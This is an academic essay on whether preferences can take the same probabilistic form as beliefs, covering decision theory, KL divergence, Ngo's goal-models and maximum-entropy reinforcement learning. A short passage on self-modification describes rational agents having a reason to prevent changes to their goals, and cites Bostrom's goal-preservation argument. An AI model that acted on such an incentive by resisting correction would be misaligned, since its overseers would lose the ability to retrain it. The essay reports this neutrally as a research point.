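# Representing goals as beliefs: can preferences and beliefs be the same kind of thing?

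## Beliefs, preferences and what it would mean for them to be the same kind of thing

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, normally uses probabilities to represent what an agent believes and separate utilities to represent what she wants. Representing goals as beliefs is the proposal to write both in one form, so that wants and beliefs can affect each other through the kind of reasoning that already links one belief to another. Philosophers who think desires are a kind of belief, neuroscientists who model the brain as a prediction device, and recent writers on the theory of agency have all proposed versions of it. They do not all mean the same thing by it, and explaining the differences takes a few tools from probability theory and one distinction from the philosophy of action.

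### Credence and conditioning

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms for credences that most Bayesians (those who treat belief as a matter of probability) accept. At any one moment, the credences in a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true must not be negative and must add up to 1. The other norm governs change. When the agent learns some evidence E, she drops every possibility that E rules out to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. Her new credence in X is then her old credence in X given E:

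P_new(X) = P(X given E)

This is conditioning. Suppose a thirsty woman arrives at a rented cottage. She does not know whether the tap water is safe, or whether the owner has put a warning notice in the kitchen. Owners sometimes forget to put notices up, and sometimes forget to take them down, so she starts with these credences:

| | Notice | No notice |
|---|---|---|
| Water contaminated | 0.08 | 0.02 |
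| Water clean | 0.02 | 0.88 |

Her credence that the water is contaminated is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. She walks into the kitchen and sees a notice, so both entries under "No notice" go to zero. The two that remain add up to 0.10, so she multiplies each by ten, and her credence in contamination rises to 0.8. Given a notice, contamination was four times as probable as clean water before she looked, and it still is, because conditioning preserves ratios of this kind.

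### Utility and expected utility

A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The woman would most like to drink and feel refreshed, next to stay thirsty, and least of all to drink and fall ill. Any three descending numbers would record that order, but numbers that record only an order can't be used to weigh risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with a pair of even gambles. A gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of a gamble between 0 and 5. But if the numbers give only a ranking, the 5 could be replaced with a 10, because that outcome would still rank highest. The second gamble would then average 5 and beat the first.

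Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to derive numerical utilities from preferences about gambles. If illness has a utility of 0 and refreshment has a utility of 1, we can offer the woman a gamble between the two and vary the odds until she is indifferent between gambling and staying thirsty. If she is indifferent when the chance of refreshment is 3/4, staying thirsty has a utility of 0.75.

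The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If illness were at 1 and refreshment at 5, staying thirsty would be at 4, and her preferences would be the same. In general, a utility scale u expresses the same preferences as any scale a·u + b with a > 0, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperatures. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are meaningful. Credences can't be rescaled in this way, because the lowest possible credence is always 0 and the total must be 1.

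The expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome given option) × u(outcome)

Before the woman sees the notice, drinking from the tap has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, against 0.75 for staying thirsty, so orthodox theory tells her to drink. After the notice, drinking is worth 0.2 and she should leave the tap alone. (On the other scale the figures are 4.6 and then 1.8, against a constant 4, and the advice is the same.)

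In this story, her utilities for feeling refreshed, staying thirsty and falling ill did not change. Only her wish to drink from this particular tap weakened. That wish is an instrumental desire, a desire for something as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) contrasts instrumental desires with intrinsic desires, which are for things wanted at least partly for themselves. So the orthodox theory already lets beliefs affect some desires, and a proposal to merge beliefs and desires has to offer more than that.

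### How far apart two distributions are

A probability distribution is any assignment of probabilities to a full set of possibilities, such as the woman's credences before she read the notice, or her credences afterwards. The usual measure of how far one distribution p lies from another distribution q is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, defines for a list of separate possibilities as

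KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of each possibility's probability under p to its probability under q, weighted by its probability under p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal. Possibilities with zero probability under p contribute nothing. If any possibility has some probability under p but none under q, the divergence is infinite.

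The woman's credences in contaminated and clean water went from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.8, 0.2). The divergence of the new pair from the old is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), about 1.36. The divergence of the old pair from the new is about 1.15. Because the result depends on the order of the distributions, divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and one must specify the order.

### Direction of fit and the Humean view

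These numbers don't determine which states are beliefs and which are desires. To distinguish them, philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have mostly appealed to direction of fit, the idea that beliefs should change to match the world, while the world should change to match desires. If there is no beer in the fridge and the woman believes there is, her belief is mistaken and she should drop it, but if she wants there to be some, there is nothing wrong with her desire and she has a reason to go to the shop.

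Philosophers still dispute what this means literally. The *Desire* entry gives a reading in terms of norms (beliefs ought to conform to the world, and the world ought to conform to desires) and a reading in terms of causes (the world tends to produce true beliefs, and desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them). The two readings can classify the same state differently. The entry describes Dennis Stampe's nervous tennis player, who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose belief disposes him to serve that way. His belief helps to cause the double fault, even though he does not want one.

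The Humean view is that beliefs and desires are distinct and that action needs both. David Hume wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions", which Lewis, in *Desire as belief II* (1996), takes to mean that our actions serve our values according to our credences. Lewis's earlier *Desire as belief* (1988) presents the part about motivation as the claim that without any desires, nothing would incline us to one act over another. Sinhababu's *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008) defends a strong version on which there is no action without desire. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), divide the view into separable claims: explaining why someone takes a means to an end requires both a belief and a desire, desires do not reduce to beliefs, and only desires have the power to motivate. They use "desire" broadly enough to include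 approval, esteem and even the judgement that an act is one's duty.

Hume's suspicion of necessary connections between distinct things lies behind this. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that he thought no belief requires a particular desire, or vice versa, even in a perfectly rational agent. Junker and colleagues quote Lewis's own formula, "Any values can go with any credences".

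The formula is plausible only for what the woman cares about for its own sake, since her wish to drink from the tap did depend on her credences. Another guest with the same evidence might want to fall ill, perhaps to get out of a wedding, and would be more eager to drink after reading the notice. A Humean can find this guest very odd but cannot say he has made a mistake about probabilities.

### Three claims about sameness

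The statement that goals and beliefs are the same kind of thing often does not contradict Hume, although it sounds as if it does. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) proposes replacing utility functions with "goal-models", each of them "the same type of thing as a world-model" except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo admits that the idea is still vague, since it is unclear what a world-model is, but it preserves the difference between wanting and thinking. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark make a much stronger claim that removes this difference, writing that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Yon, Heyes and Press quote this passage in order to dispute it in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020). Saying that goals and beliefs are the same kind of thing can be a claim about format, content or attitude, and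 it helps to separate the three.

**Same format.** On this claim beliefs and preferences are both probability distributions, and that is all. Credences already have this form. Preferences need rewriting as a goal distribution, which gives more probability to the outcomes the agent wants more. Let the woman's goal distribution put 0.90 on feeling refreshed, 0.09 on staying thirsty and 0.01 on illness; the numbers are only for illustration. To say that her goals and beliefs "interact by inference" now means that both can enter the same calculations. KL divergence, for instance, can compare what she expects from an act with what she wants:

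| | Drink from the tap | Stay thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | 0.23 | 2.41 |
| After the notice | 3.20 | 2.41 |

Each figure measures how far the outcomes she expects diverge from her goal distribution, so smaller is better. She would have drunk the water before the news about it, but now she does not. Maximizing expected utility would lead her to the same choices. The news changed only her predictions, and her goal distribution stayed the same.

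This is a weak commitment about the mind. The proportions of flour, water and salt in a bread dough are also non-negative numbers that add up to 1, but they are neither beliefs nor desires.

The mild version of this claim is that beliefs and desires have the same kind of content, built from the same concepts. Lewis assumes this, since he assigns both values and credences to propositions, which he treats as classes of fully specific possibilities. Some philosophers disagree and hold that the object of a desire for tea is tea, not a state of affairs. The *Desire* entry replies that there is normally a fact about what would satisfy the desire, such as owning a cup of tea or drinking it, soon or some day. If the mild version is right, inference can connect beliefs to desires through the shared concepts. The woman learns that this water is contaminated. She knows that contaminated water makes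 people ill, and she is averse to being ill, so the news bears directly on her aversion. If her desires concerned only the dryness of her throat, something would first have to connect that dryness with the content of a warning notice.

On the bold version, desires are beliefs about what is good, so to want a drink is to believe that a drink would be good. The Desire-as-Belief thesis states this idea in degrees: a rational agent desires A exactly as strongly as she believes that A is good. The notice is then ordinary evidence about value. It lowers the woman's credence that drinking from this tap would be good, and her desire to drink either is that credence or falls with it.

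On the **same attitude** view, beliefs and desires play the same role in the agent and are revised by the same rule. In Clark's *Beyond desire?* (2020), desires emerge as webs of prior "beliefs". This account belongs to the same family as active inference, the theory that perception and action both reduce the mismatch between an agent's predictive model and what she observes. On this view, a thirsty woman has no separate desire for water. She expects something like "when I am thirsty, I drink water", and makes this true by going to the tap.

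On this claim, interacting by inference means that the notice revises that expectation the way evidence revises any other. The case comes from Colin Klein, who, as Junker and colleagues recount, uses it as an objection. The expectation must resist evidence, or a long afternoon without a drink would lead the woman to conclude that she is not someone who drinks when thirsty. Yet it must also give way to evidence that the water is bad. Yon and colleagues raise a related worry that a single state cannot represent both where an agent's hand is now and her wish to have it around a mug at once. Neither problem arises if one makes only the format claim. Suppose the woman learns that there is no other water and that she will certainly go to bed thirsty. Her credence in feeling refreshed tonight drops to zero. If her goal distribution were also one of her credences, and both were updated by conditioning,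 the probability it gives to feeling refreshed would drop to zero too, and she would stop wanting a drink on learning that she could not have one. If the goal distribution only shares the format of a credence, that probability stays at 0.90.

Each claim can be true of an agent when the others are false. For example, only the claim about format is true of the woman if her goals are a probability distribution over states of her throat and stomach, her credences are a probability distribution over pipes and notices, and only her credences respond to evidence. The two distributions then share no concepts and follow no common rule. Junker and colleagues argue that one recent branch of predictive theories of the mind is already Humean about attitude, since an agent it describes can believe she is in one state while desiring to be in another.

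In orthodox decision theory, beliefs and desires share content without sharing the rest, at least on the mild version. The proposition that she drinks contaminated water gets both a credence and a value, which are on different scales and serve different purposes. The bold version is harder to isolate. If a desire is a belief about the good, it presumably obeys whatever rule beliefs obey. But a thesis about matching degrees is weaker, because two distinct states can match, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer matches the temperature of the room. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2016) states the Desire-as-Belief thesis as a match of this sort, between how strongly a rational person desires something and how far she believes or expects it to be good. Lewis was less inclined to separate the readings. In a passage that Hájek and Pettit quote, he treats desires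 necessarily connected to beliefs, beliefs that function as desires, and states that are "at once beliefs and desires" as equivalent descriptions.

Beliefs and preferences could be alike in attitude alone. An agent might have no probabilities, only all-or-nothing expectations. When an expectation does not match what she finds, she acts to make it true if she can and drops it if she cannot. Some of her expectations are about her throat and stomach, others are about pipes and notices, and the two groups share no concepts. The same rule governs all of them, and she has no separate set of desires for a Humean to point to.

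## Why one would want goals and beliefs in one format

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to work independently on the theory of agency, argues for putting goals into the same form as beliefs. He made part of the case in March 2025, while sketching a "scale-free" theory of agency, which would describe a person, a company and the competing drives inside one head in the same terms. He made the rest in *On Goal-Models* in February 2026. He objects that expected utility treats beliefs and goals as wholly separate, whereas real agents build both from the same concepts, so when a concept changes, both change. He adds that a shared form would let us say how far a belief is from a goal. He also thinks a goal such as building a great cathedral is more like a detailed model of one thing than a score for every possible world.

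### When a concept changes

In *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, Richardson and Halpern (2020) describe Grok, who is visiting a neighboring district. She is 95% confident that the law there bans guns and 10% confident that it bans floomps, which she knows only from brief conversations with locals. After a few hours and a traumatic experience, she is 92% confident that "floomp" is another word for gun.

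The story concerns only beliefs, but we can give Grok goals too. Suppose she meant to take a floomp home for her brother and never wants to own a gun. Until today these goals didn't conflict. Now she can't satisfy both, and she will presumably take the floomp off her shopping list. A change in one concept has altered both her view of the law and her plans for presents, which is the pattern Ngo has in mind.

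A utility function can handle this case, though. Suppose a harmless floomp has a utility of 1, going home empty-handed 0, and owning a gun −10. If Grok's credence that floomps are guns was initially 0.01, buying one had an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89, and she should have bought it. At a credence of 0.92, the expected utility is 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × (−10) = −9.12. Ordinary conditioning changes whether she wants the floomp but not what she wants for its own sake, just as when the woman in the cottage read the warning notice. Ngo's premise counts against expected utility only if the agent's old list of possibilities was missing something.

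Decision theorists have studied such cases under the name of growing awareness. Their best-known rule is reverse Bayesianism, which Karni and Vierø introduced in 2013. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it as an equality of ratios. For any two events E and F that the agent could already describe,

P_new(E) / P_new(F) = P_old(E) / P_old(F)

*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the rule to someone who samples objects and finds a kind she has never seen. The discovery does not change the relative likelihoods of the familiar kinds. So there is at least a partial rule for how credences should respond to new concepts, and it could apply to goals if they were probabilities too.

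Borrowing it can go badly wrong. The thirsty woman's goal distribution put 0.90 on feeling refreshed, 0.09 on staying thirsty and 0.01 on illness. Assume this time that she knows the water is clean. She reads in a guidebook that the area has twenty springs and that her tap draws on the seventh. She doesn't care which spring it is, but "refreshed" now covers twenty outcomes, and the rule keeps their total at 0.90 without specifying how to divide it. If she divides it evenly, each outcome gets 0.045. Drinking is certain to lead to one particular outcome, so its divergence from her goal distribution rises from ln(1/0.90), about 0.11, to ln(1/0.045), about 3.10. Staying thirsty still scores 2.41, which is now the lower divergence, so she doesn't drink.

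With a utility function she would have kept drinking, because she could give each of the twenty new outcomes the same utility as the old one. Moving the whole 0.90 to the seventh spring would repair the goal distribution, but her goals would then depend on her beliefs about plumbing. If she does care about a new distinction, neither format determines what value she should put on it.

The worst case is a concept that turns out not to fit the world at all. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent with a utility function over the states of some model, which it later replaces with a better one. The agent can't evaluate anything in the new model until it translates the function. The translation is sometimes easy, as when utility depends on temperature, which in turn depends on the movement of atoms. But someone who wants above all to save her soul, and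 then becomes convinced that there are no souls, has nothing to translate "soul" into. A reader of *On Goal-Models* argued that goal-models would be strictly necessary for handling such crises in general, because a goal that includes an account of how its parts fit together gives the agent something to rebuild it from. This argument is only partly plausible, because the account need not consist of probabilities.

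The same paper on ontological crises mentions that one can avoid the problem by defining utility over percepts, the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same when its concepts change. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a Bayesian agent, defines utility this way. Cole Wyeth, defending AIXI against Ngo, pointed out that a working approximation of it keeps beliefs and goals separate, takes its goals from a reward signal, and still learns a wide variety of games from scratch. Ngo replied that the two views converge for agents that can plan almost perfectly. For other agents, he said, we don't know what it means to act "approximately" like an agent with separate beliefs and goals, because such agents, as currently defined, can't learn new concepts. A reward signal avoids this problem, but only for goals about inputs. The woman in the cottage wants not to fall ill, whereas an agent that wanted only to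 see a reassuring color on a test strip would be equally happy with a faulty strip that showed that color.

An agent's beliefs and goals can also share concepts without sharing a format. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal for training AI agents, starts with a model that learns to predict observations, then defines utility functions over sequences of that model's internal states. The goal uses the same concepts as the beliefs, but it is still a utility function. So the premise about concepts supports the claim that beliefs and goals can have the same content, which Lewis took for granted, but the case for one format needs a different argument.

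### Distances and cathedrals

Ngo holds that neither the distance between a belief and a goal nor moving towards a goal makes sense in terms of utility. This is a little too strong, because a distance in utility can be calculated. Before she saw the notice, the woman's expected utility from drinking was 0.9 and the best outcome had a utility of 1, so she was 0.1 short. But that figure depends on the arbitrary unit of her utility scale, while KL divergence doesn't require choosing a unit for utility. A more useful difference is that the utility gap doesn't show what to change. If the agent has a model of how things are and another of how she wants them, she can compare the two part by part, and each mismatch suggests something to do. Ngo compares this to a rocket locked on to a target, which keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad a miss in each direction would be.

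Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". The usual examples of utility functions take a few simple features, such as the goods a household consumes, and assign a number to practically any world. An architect's goal-model of a cathedral includes a sense of how the nave, windows and vaulting should fit together, which no formula over simple features captures. But she may have no answer if asked whether she would take a 30% chance of one cathedral over a 60% chance of another. Ngo suspects this is the wrong question, since great artists are great partly because they won't compromise.

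He also says that it might be very hard to score how far a given cathedral is from the ideal, which is in tension with presenting distance as an advantage. Perhaps the architect can tell which changes are improvements without knowing how far she has left to go. Those judgments are enough to guide her, but they can also mislead her. A half-built nave on bad foundations looks much more like a cathedral than an empty field does, yet she may have to demolish it before she can build the cathedral.

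Ngo accepts that steering makes most sense close to the goal. A student who wants to run a major company must first choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed, and expected utility suits that kind of choice well. He tries to trace even these choices back to steering by arguing that people pick the plans that best maintain their picture of themselves ("I'm successful"). When a reader asked where such pictures come from, the reply was that they fit earlier ones and ultimately depend on what the brain has rewarded. A reward is a score, so this account of goals still depends on a score.

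A utility function over cathedrals could have a great deal of internal structure too. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) develops a close analogy between probabilities and utilities, and uses graphs to break a large utility function into smaller related parts, as other graphs do for probability distributions. Ngo can still object that a utility function must rank every possible world, while the architect has no opinion about most of them.

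### Gillen's objections

The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen liked the point about concepts but doubted that the new theories would achieve what they promised. He wrote that all of them are flexible enough to explain anything, and that a detailed model of active inference ends up "pretty much formally equivalent" to expected utility maximization. Ngo had already granted much of this. He said that active inference agents maximize expected utility if we take the logarithm of each goal probability as a utility and set aside the value of information.

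However, agents who make the same choices now may revise differently later. Before the guidebook, the woman would have drunk the water whether we described her with utilities or with a goal distribution, but afterwards the two descriptions no longer matched. The reader of *On Goal-Models* who thought goal-models were necessary for ontological crises also compared the difference between a goal-model and a utility function to the difference between a program and a table of its outputs. Two programs can produce the same table and still behave differently once someone edits them. The equivalence Gillen describes holds for a fixed set of outcomes, but Ngo's argument is about what happens when that set changes.

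Gillen's worry about stability is harder to answer. He wants a theory that helps people build safe AI, so he wants an agent that keeps aiming at known outcomes "even when it discovers facts and concepts we don't know about". Ngo, by contrast, starts from goals that shift along with concepts. Gillen also expects conflict between the parts of an agent to be messy and sensitive to detail, which would make it hard to show that the whole agent is stable. He grants that no existing theory of limited agents ensures stability either, but he finds other research more promising. Another commenter asked why we should want stable goals instead of a stable process for revising them, since someone who endorses the process may accept whatever goals it produces.

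In orthodox theory, agents have some protection against changes to their goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes agents that score the future with their current utility function from agents that score it with the function they will have by then. An agent that uses its current function will usually count a change of goals as a loss, and so has a reason to prevent it. Ngo's earlier post *Coalitional agency* discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a wide range of agents would preserve their goals. But this protection lasts only while the current function still applies to the states the agent believes in, so it doesn't help an agent whose goals refer to souls once it stops believing in them.

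### A model made of parts that disagree

Ngo defines goal-models by their likeness to world-models, which he leaves undefined. One precise notion of a world-model is a predictive model of the environment. Richens, Everitt and Abel prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalize across multi-step tasks must have learned such a model, and that one can extract it from the agent's policy. Ngo thinks defining world-models by prediction is like defining a parliament as a device that generates laws, which is correct but leaves out the bargaining. He suspects that a world-model consists of many partial models that sometimes disagree, and that the real question is how they reach a consensus.

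Probabilistic dependency graphs are one candidate for an answer. Grok's beliefs after her bad experience do not fit together. If floomps are illegal with probability 0.1, and guns have the same legal status as floomps with probability 0.92, then guns should be illegal with probability 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.164, and she had said 0.95. A Bayesian network, the standard graph for such problems, always represents a consistent distribution, so Grok would have to give something up before she could draw one. A dependency graph keeps all three beliefs side by side. It then scores any candidate distribution μ by how far it departs from each of them:

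Incompatibility(μ) = Σ β × KL(μ‖belief)

The sum runs over the beliefs, β is Grok's confidence in each, and each divergence is computed only on the part of μ that the belief concerns. With equal confidence in all three, the best-scoring distribution makes guns illegal with probability 0.66 and floomps illegal with probability 0.37. If she later decides that she misheard the word, she can delete the link and recover her old beliefs, which conditioning would not allow.

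Ngo distrusts any single, global measure of inconsistency and would prefer the parts to settle most disagreements locally. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava et al., 2026) describes a procedure of this sort, in which an agent repeatedly attends to some of its beliefs and adjusts only those under its control. The paper also puts goals into the graph, which contains a belief about the state of the world, a utility function, and an account of how actions and states produce outcomes. An added constraint, nicknamed "Faith", treats an outcome as less credible the worse it is, so that expecting something bad counts as an inconsistency.

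If the agent holds its belief about the world fixed and picks the act that leaves the least inconsistency, it maximizes expected utility. If Faith gets unlimited weight and the belief does not, the agent picks whichever act has the best possible result. The woman in the cottage would then drink even after reading the notice, because the water might still be clean.

Goals and beliefs interact within one calculation here, but the agent can remove an inconsistency between them by changing its act, its preferences or its belief about the world. Changing the belief for this reason is wishful thinking, which Samiei and colleagues point out may lead to more inconsistency later. To exclude it, they use a "control mask", a separate setting that determines which parts of the graph may change. The mask, rather than the format, then distinguishes belief from desire, much as direction of fit does.

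### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo's own proposal, which he calls coalitional agency, runs into a similar difficulty. He pictures an agent as a coalition of subagents, each a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, and asks how they could combine their views without giving any subagent a reason to cheat. Active inference normally averages conflicting predictions, weighted by precision. Ngo objects that a subagent could gain by misreporting its prediction, so he proposes that the subagents trade in a prediction market instead. Those that predict well would make money, and any trader who noticed a logical inconsistency in the prices could profit by correcting it.

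Ngo rejects using the same market to choose actions, although predictive theories treat an action as a kind of prediction, because expecting a plan differs from wanting it. A trader who expects a complex plan to happen can profit from predicting any piece of it, but a subagent that wants the plan to happen needs every piece to succeed. He therefore suggests an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the resulting reward.

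He turns to voting for values because there is no ground truth to settle bets about them. For example, seeing whether it rains tomorrow would not settle a bet on whether rain would be good. Vladimir Nesov suggested running a market for values alongside the one for probabilities, but conceded that it could not be a prediction market in the usual sense, since its prices would depend on what the coalition eventually decided.

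This brings back much of the separation that Ngo set out to remove. Events correct the market and rewards correct the auction, but neither corrects the vote. The auction also needs a source of rewards, and rewards are not predictions. Beliefs and goals still share the same concepts, though. A subagent that learns what a floomp is will trade, bid and vote differently, with no need to translate what it learned from its beliefs into its goals.

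The scale-free ambition also has a drawback. *Hierarchical Agency*, which also calls for a scale-free theory, requires that agents combine into something of the same type, and gives an example that fails this requirement, in which agents vote and the result is a contract. Ngo acknowledges that a decision procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own, even when its members do, and hopes that more complex procedures will supply them. If they do this as he suggests, the coalition's beliefs will be market prices and its values will be the results of votes, so a Humean could easily tell the two apart.

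## A goal written as a probability distribution over outcomes

The goal distribution of the thirsty woman in the cottage followed the order of her preferences, but its numbers were made up. The usual way to calculate such numbers from utilities is

p*(x) = exp(u(x)/τ) / Z

Here p* is the goal distribution and τ (tau) is a positive number called the temperature. Z is the sum of exp(u(x)/τ) over all outcomes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since Z is the same for every outcome, writers often shorten the formula to p*(x) ∝ exp(u(x)/τ), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

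### From utilities to probabilities

The exponential converts utility gaps into probability ratios. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so the ratio of two goal probabilities should depend only on the gap between the two utilities. If coffee is three times as probable as tea, and tea is twice as probable as nothing, then coffee is six times as probable as nothing. The utility gap between coffee and nothing is the sum of the other two gaps, so the function from gaps to ratios must turn sums into products. The only increasing functions that do this are exponentials, exp(gap/τ).

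Suppose a customer in a café has a utility of 2 for coffee, 1 for tea and 0 for nothing. With τ = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing by this total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Each extra unit of utility multiplies the probability by about 2.72. At other temperatures the same utilities give other distributions:

| Temperature | Coffee | Tea | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
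| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 |

Ortega and Braun (2011) explain in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* that all the probability moves to the best outcome as the temperature falls towards zero, and spreads evenly over every outcome as the temperature rises without limit. The term "temperature" comes from physics, where the same formula describes how particles spread over energy levels.

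One can also convert probabilities into utilities. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, assign a reward to every event under three requirements. Rewards must be real numbers. They must add up, so that the reward of a coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given the coffee. They must also rank events in the same order as their probabilities. The only solution is k log p, where k is a positive constant that sets the unit. The third requirement is the debatable one. It makes sense for a system whose purposes we infer from what it tends to bring about, which is the case Ortega and Braun have in mind. But people often expect things they don't want, so this p can't be an ordinary credence.

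### Maximizing and matching

Taking the logarithm of the formula gives ln p*(x) = u(x)/τ − ln Z. If an act leads to outcomes with probabilities q, then averaging over them gives

Expected ln p* = EU(q)/τ − ln Z

Since τ and Z are the same for every act, the act with the highest expected log goal probability also has the highest expected utility. Ngo granted this equivalence to Gillen.

johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, restates it in terms of codes. An efficient code uses short descriptions for probable outcomes. In a code built for the customer's goal distribution, coffee takes 0.59 bits to describe, tea 2.03 and nothing 3.47, so maximizing expected utility means making the world cheap to describe in that code. A commenter objected that a goal can leave the world almost as hard to describe as before. If three quarters of 2^100 possible states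 are equally good, picking out one of the good ones still takes 99.58 bits.

Minimizing the KL divergence from p* is a different rule. Writing out the divergence gives

KL(q‖p*) = ln Z − EU(q)/τ − H(q)

where H(q), the entropy of q, is −Σ q(x) ln q(x). Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. For the customer, with τ = 1:

| Prospect | Expected utility | Expected ln p* | Divergence from p* |
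|---|---|---|---|
| Certain coffee | 2 | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| Coffee or tea on a coin flip | 1.5 | −0.91 | 0.21 |
| A random mix matching p* | 1.58 | −0.83 | 0 |
| Certain tea | 1 | −1.41 | 1.41 |

An agent that minimizes divergence would give up a guaranteed coffee for the random mix, and would even prefer the coin flip to the coffee. No utility function over drinks can produce these preferences, because the expected utility of a gamble is never higher than the utility of its best prize. In effect, the agent values randomness for its own sake, at a rate of τ units of utility per unit of entropy. The woman in the cottage made the same choices under both rules only because of the particular numbers in her example.

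The difference shrinks as the temperature falls. Below a temperature of about 0.72, even a customer who minimizes divergence prefers the certain coffee to the coin flip. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves a similar result for expected free energy, the score that active inference gives to plans. In the limit of zero temperature, the plan with the best score also maximizes expected reward.

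Matching and maximizing also agree if every option is equally random. johnswentworth points out that we can always arrange this by describing the outcomes in more detail. Suppose someone flips the coin whatever the customer orders, and an outcome now consists of a drink and the result of the flip. The customer is indifferent to the flip, so her goal distribution gives heads and tails equal shares. Certain coffee now diverges from it by 0.41 and the coin-flip order by 0.91, so she orders the coffee. Her tastes and each order's chances of producing each drink haven't changed. Whether matching differs from maximizing therefore depends partly on what we count as an outcome, which is awkward for anyone who thinks the matching rule describes what an agent really wants.

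### Reasons to match

Matching is still a popular rule. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a common method adds the entropy of the program's actions to the reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, note that this amounts to matching a distribution proportional to the exponential of the reward, and that it does not maximize expected utility. Ants, bees, fish, ducks, pigeons and people also spread their choices instead of always taking the best option. In one comparison that Eysenbach and Levine cite, Yale students nearly always spread their choices, while rats almost always chose the best option.

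They show that spreading choices can be the best policy when the agent doesn't know what its goal is. For example, a barista has a silent customer who wants coffee with probability 0.665, tea with probability 0.245 and water with probability 0.090. The barista keeps serving drinks, each drawn at random from a fixed distribution π, until the customer accepts one. If the customer wants x, this takes 1/π(x) servings on average. Always serving coffee never succeeds if the customer wants tea or water, while drawing from the barista's credences takes 3 servings on average. The best π is proportional to the square roots of the credences (0.51, 0.31 and 0.19) and takes 2.59 servings on average. Taking square roots has the same effect as doubling the temperature.

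The example supports matching less than it seems to. The distribution here is a credence about what someone wants, and nobody in the story wants variety. The formula also assumes that the barista forgets every refusal. A barista who remembered them would serve coffee, then tea, then water, and need only 1.42 servings on average. Eysenbach and Levine also argue that random choices are harder to exploit, as in rock-paper-scissors, and prove that matching is equivalent to playing against an opponent who chooses the reward. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) extends the argument to opponents who can also change how the environment responds.

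Ortega and Braun's 2011 paper defends randomness as a way of saving effort. Someone investing her savings has limited time to study her options, so she starts from a default way of choosing and departs from it only when the gain justifies the extra thought. If the effort of thinking counts against her gain as τ times the divergence from her default, and her default treats all options alike, then her best policy is to choose with the probabilities p*. On this account, p* describes how a limited agent chooses. This doesn't necessarily mean she wants the mixture, since with more time to think she would choose the best option more often.

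The distinction matters when several agents combine their goals. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents each agent as a distribution over outcomes and uses its logarithm as the agent's utility. It combines agents by averaging these logarithms and turning the result back into a distribution. If we combine our coffee-lover with a tea-lover who has the opposite tastes, the pair's goal distribution is 0.45 for coffee, 0.45 for tea and 0.10 for nothing.

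They also prove that all members of a group can gain by combining in this way, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. However, they compare the group with what each member would get by drawing outcomes from its own distribution. By that standard, the coffee-lover on her own has an expected log probability of −0.83, although she could get −0.41 by ordering coffee. A member that could secure its favorite outcome alone would not gain by joining.

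### Times ten, and two kinds of tea

If we multiply the customer's utilities by ten, her preferences stay the same, but her goal distribution at τ = 1 changes from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to one with almost all the probability on coffee, as in the top row of the table of temperatures. A goal distribution meant to represent her preferences shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of unit.

The standard reply is that temperature is measured in the same unit as utility, so multiplying both by ten does not change the goal distribution. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves the corresponding theorem for agents who choose at random but favor better options, and removes the ambiguity by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The customer's utilities are then 1, 0.5 and 0, and a temperature of 0.5 gives the same distribution as before.

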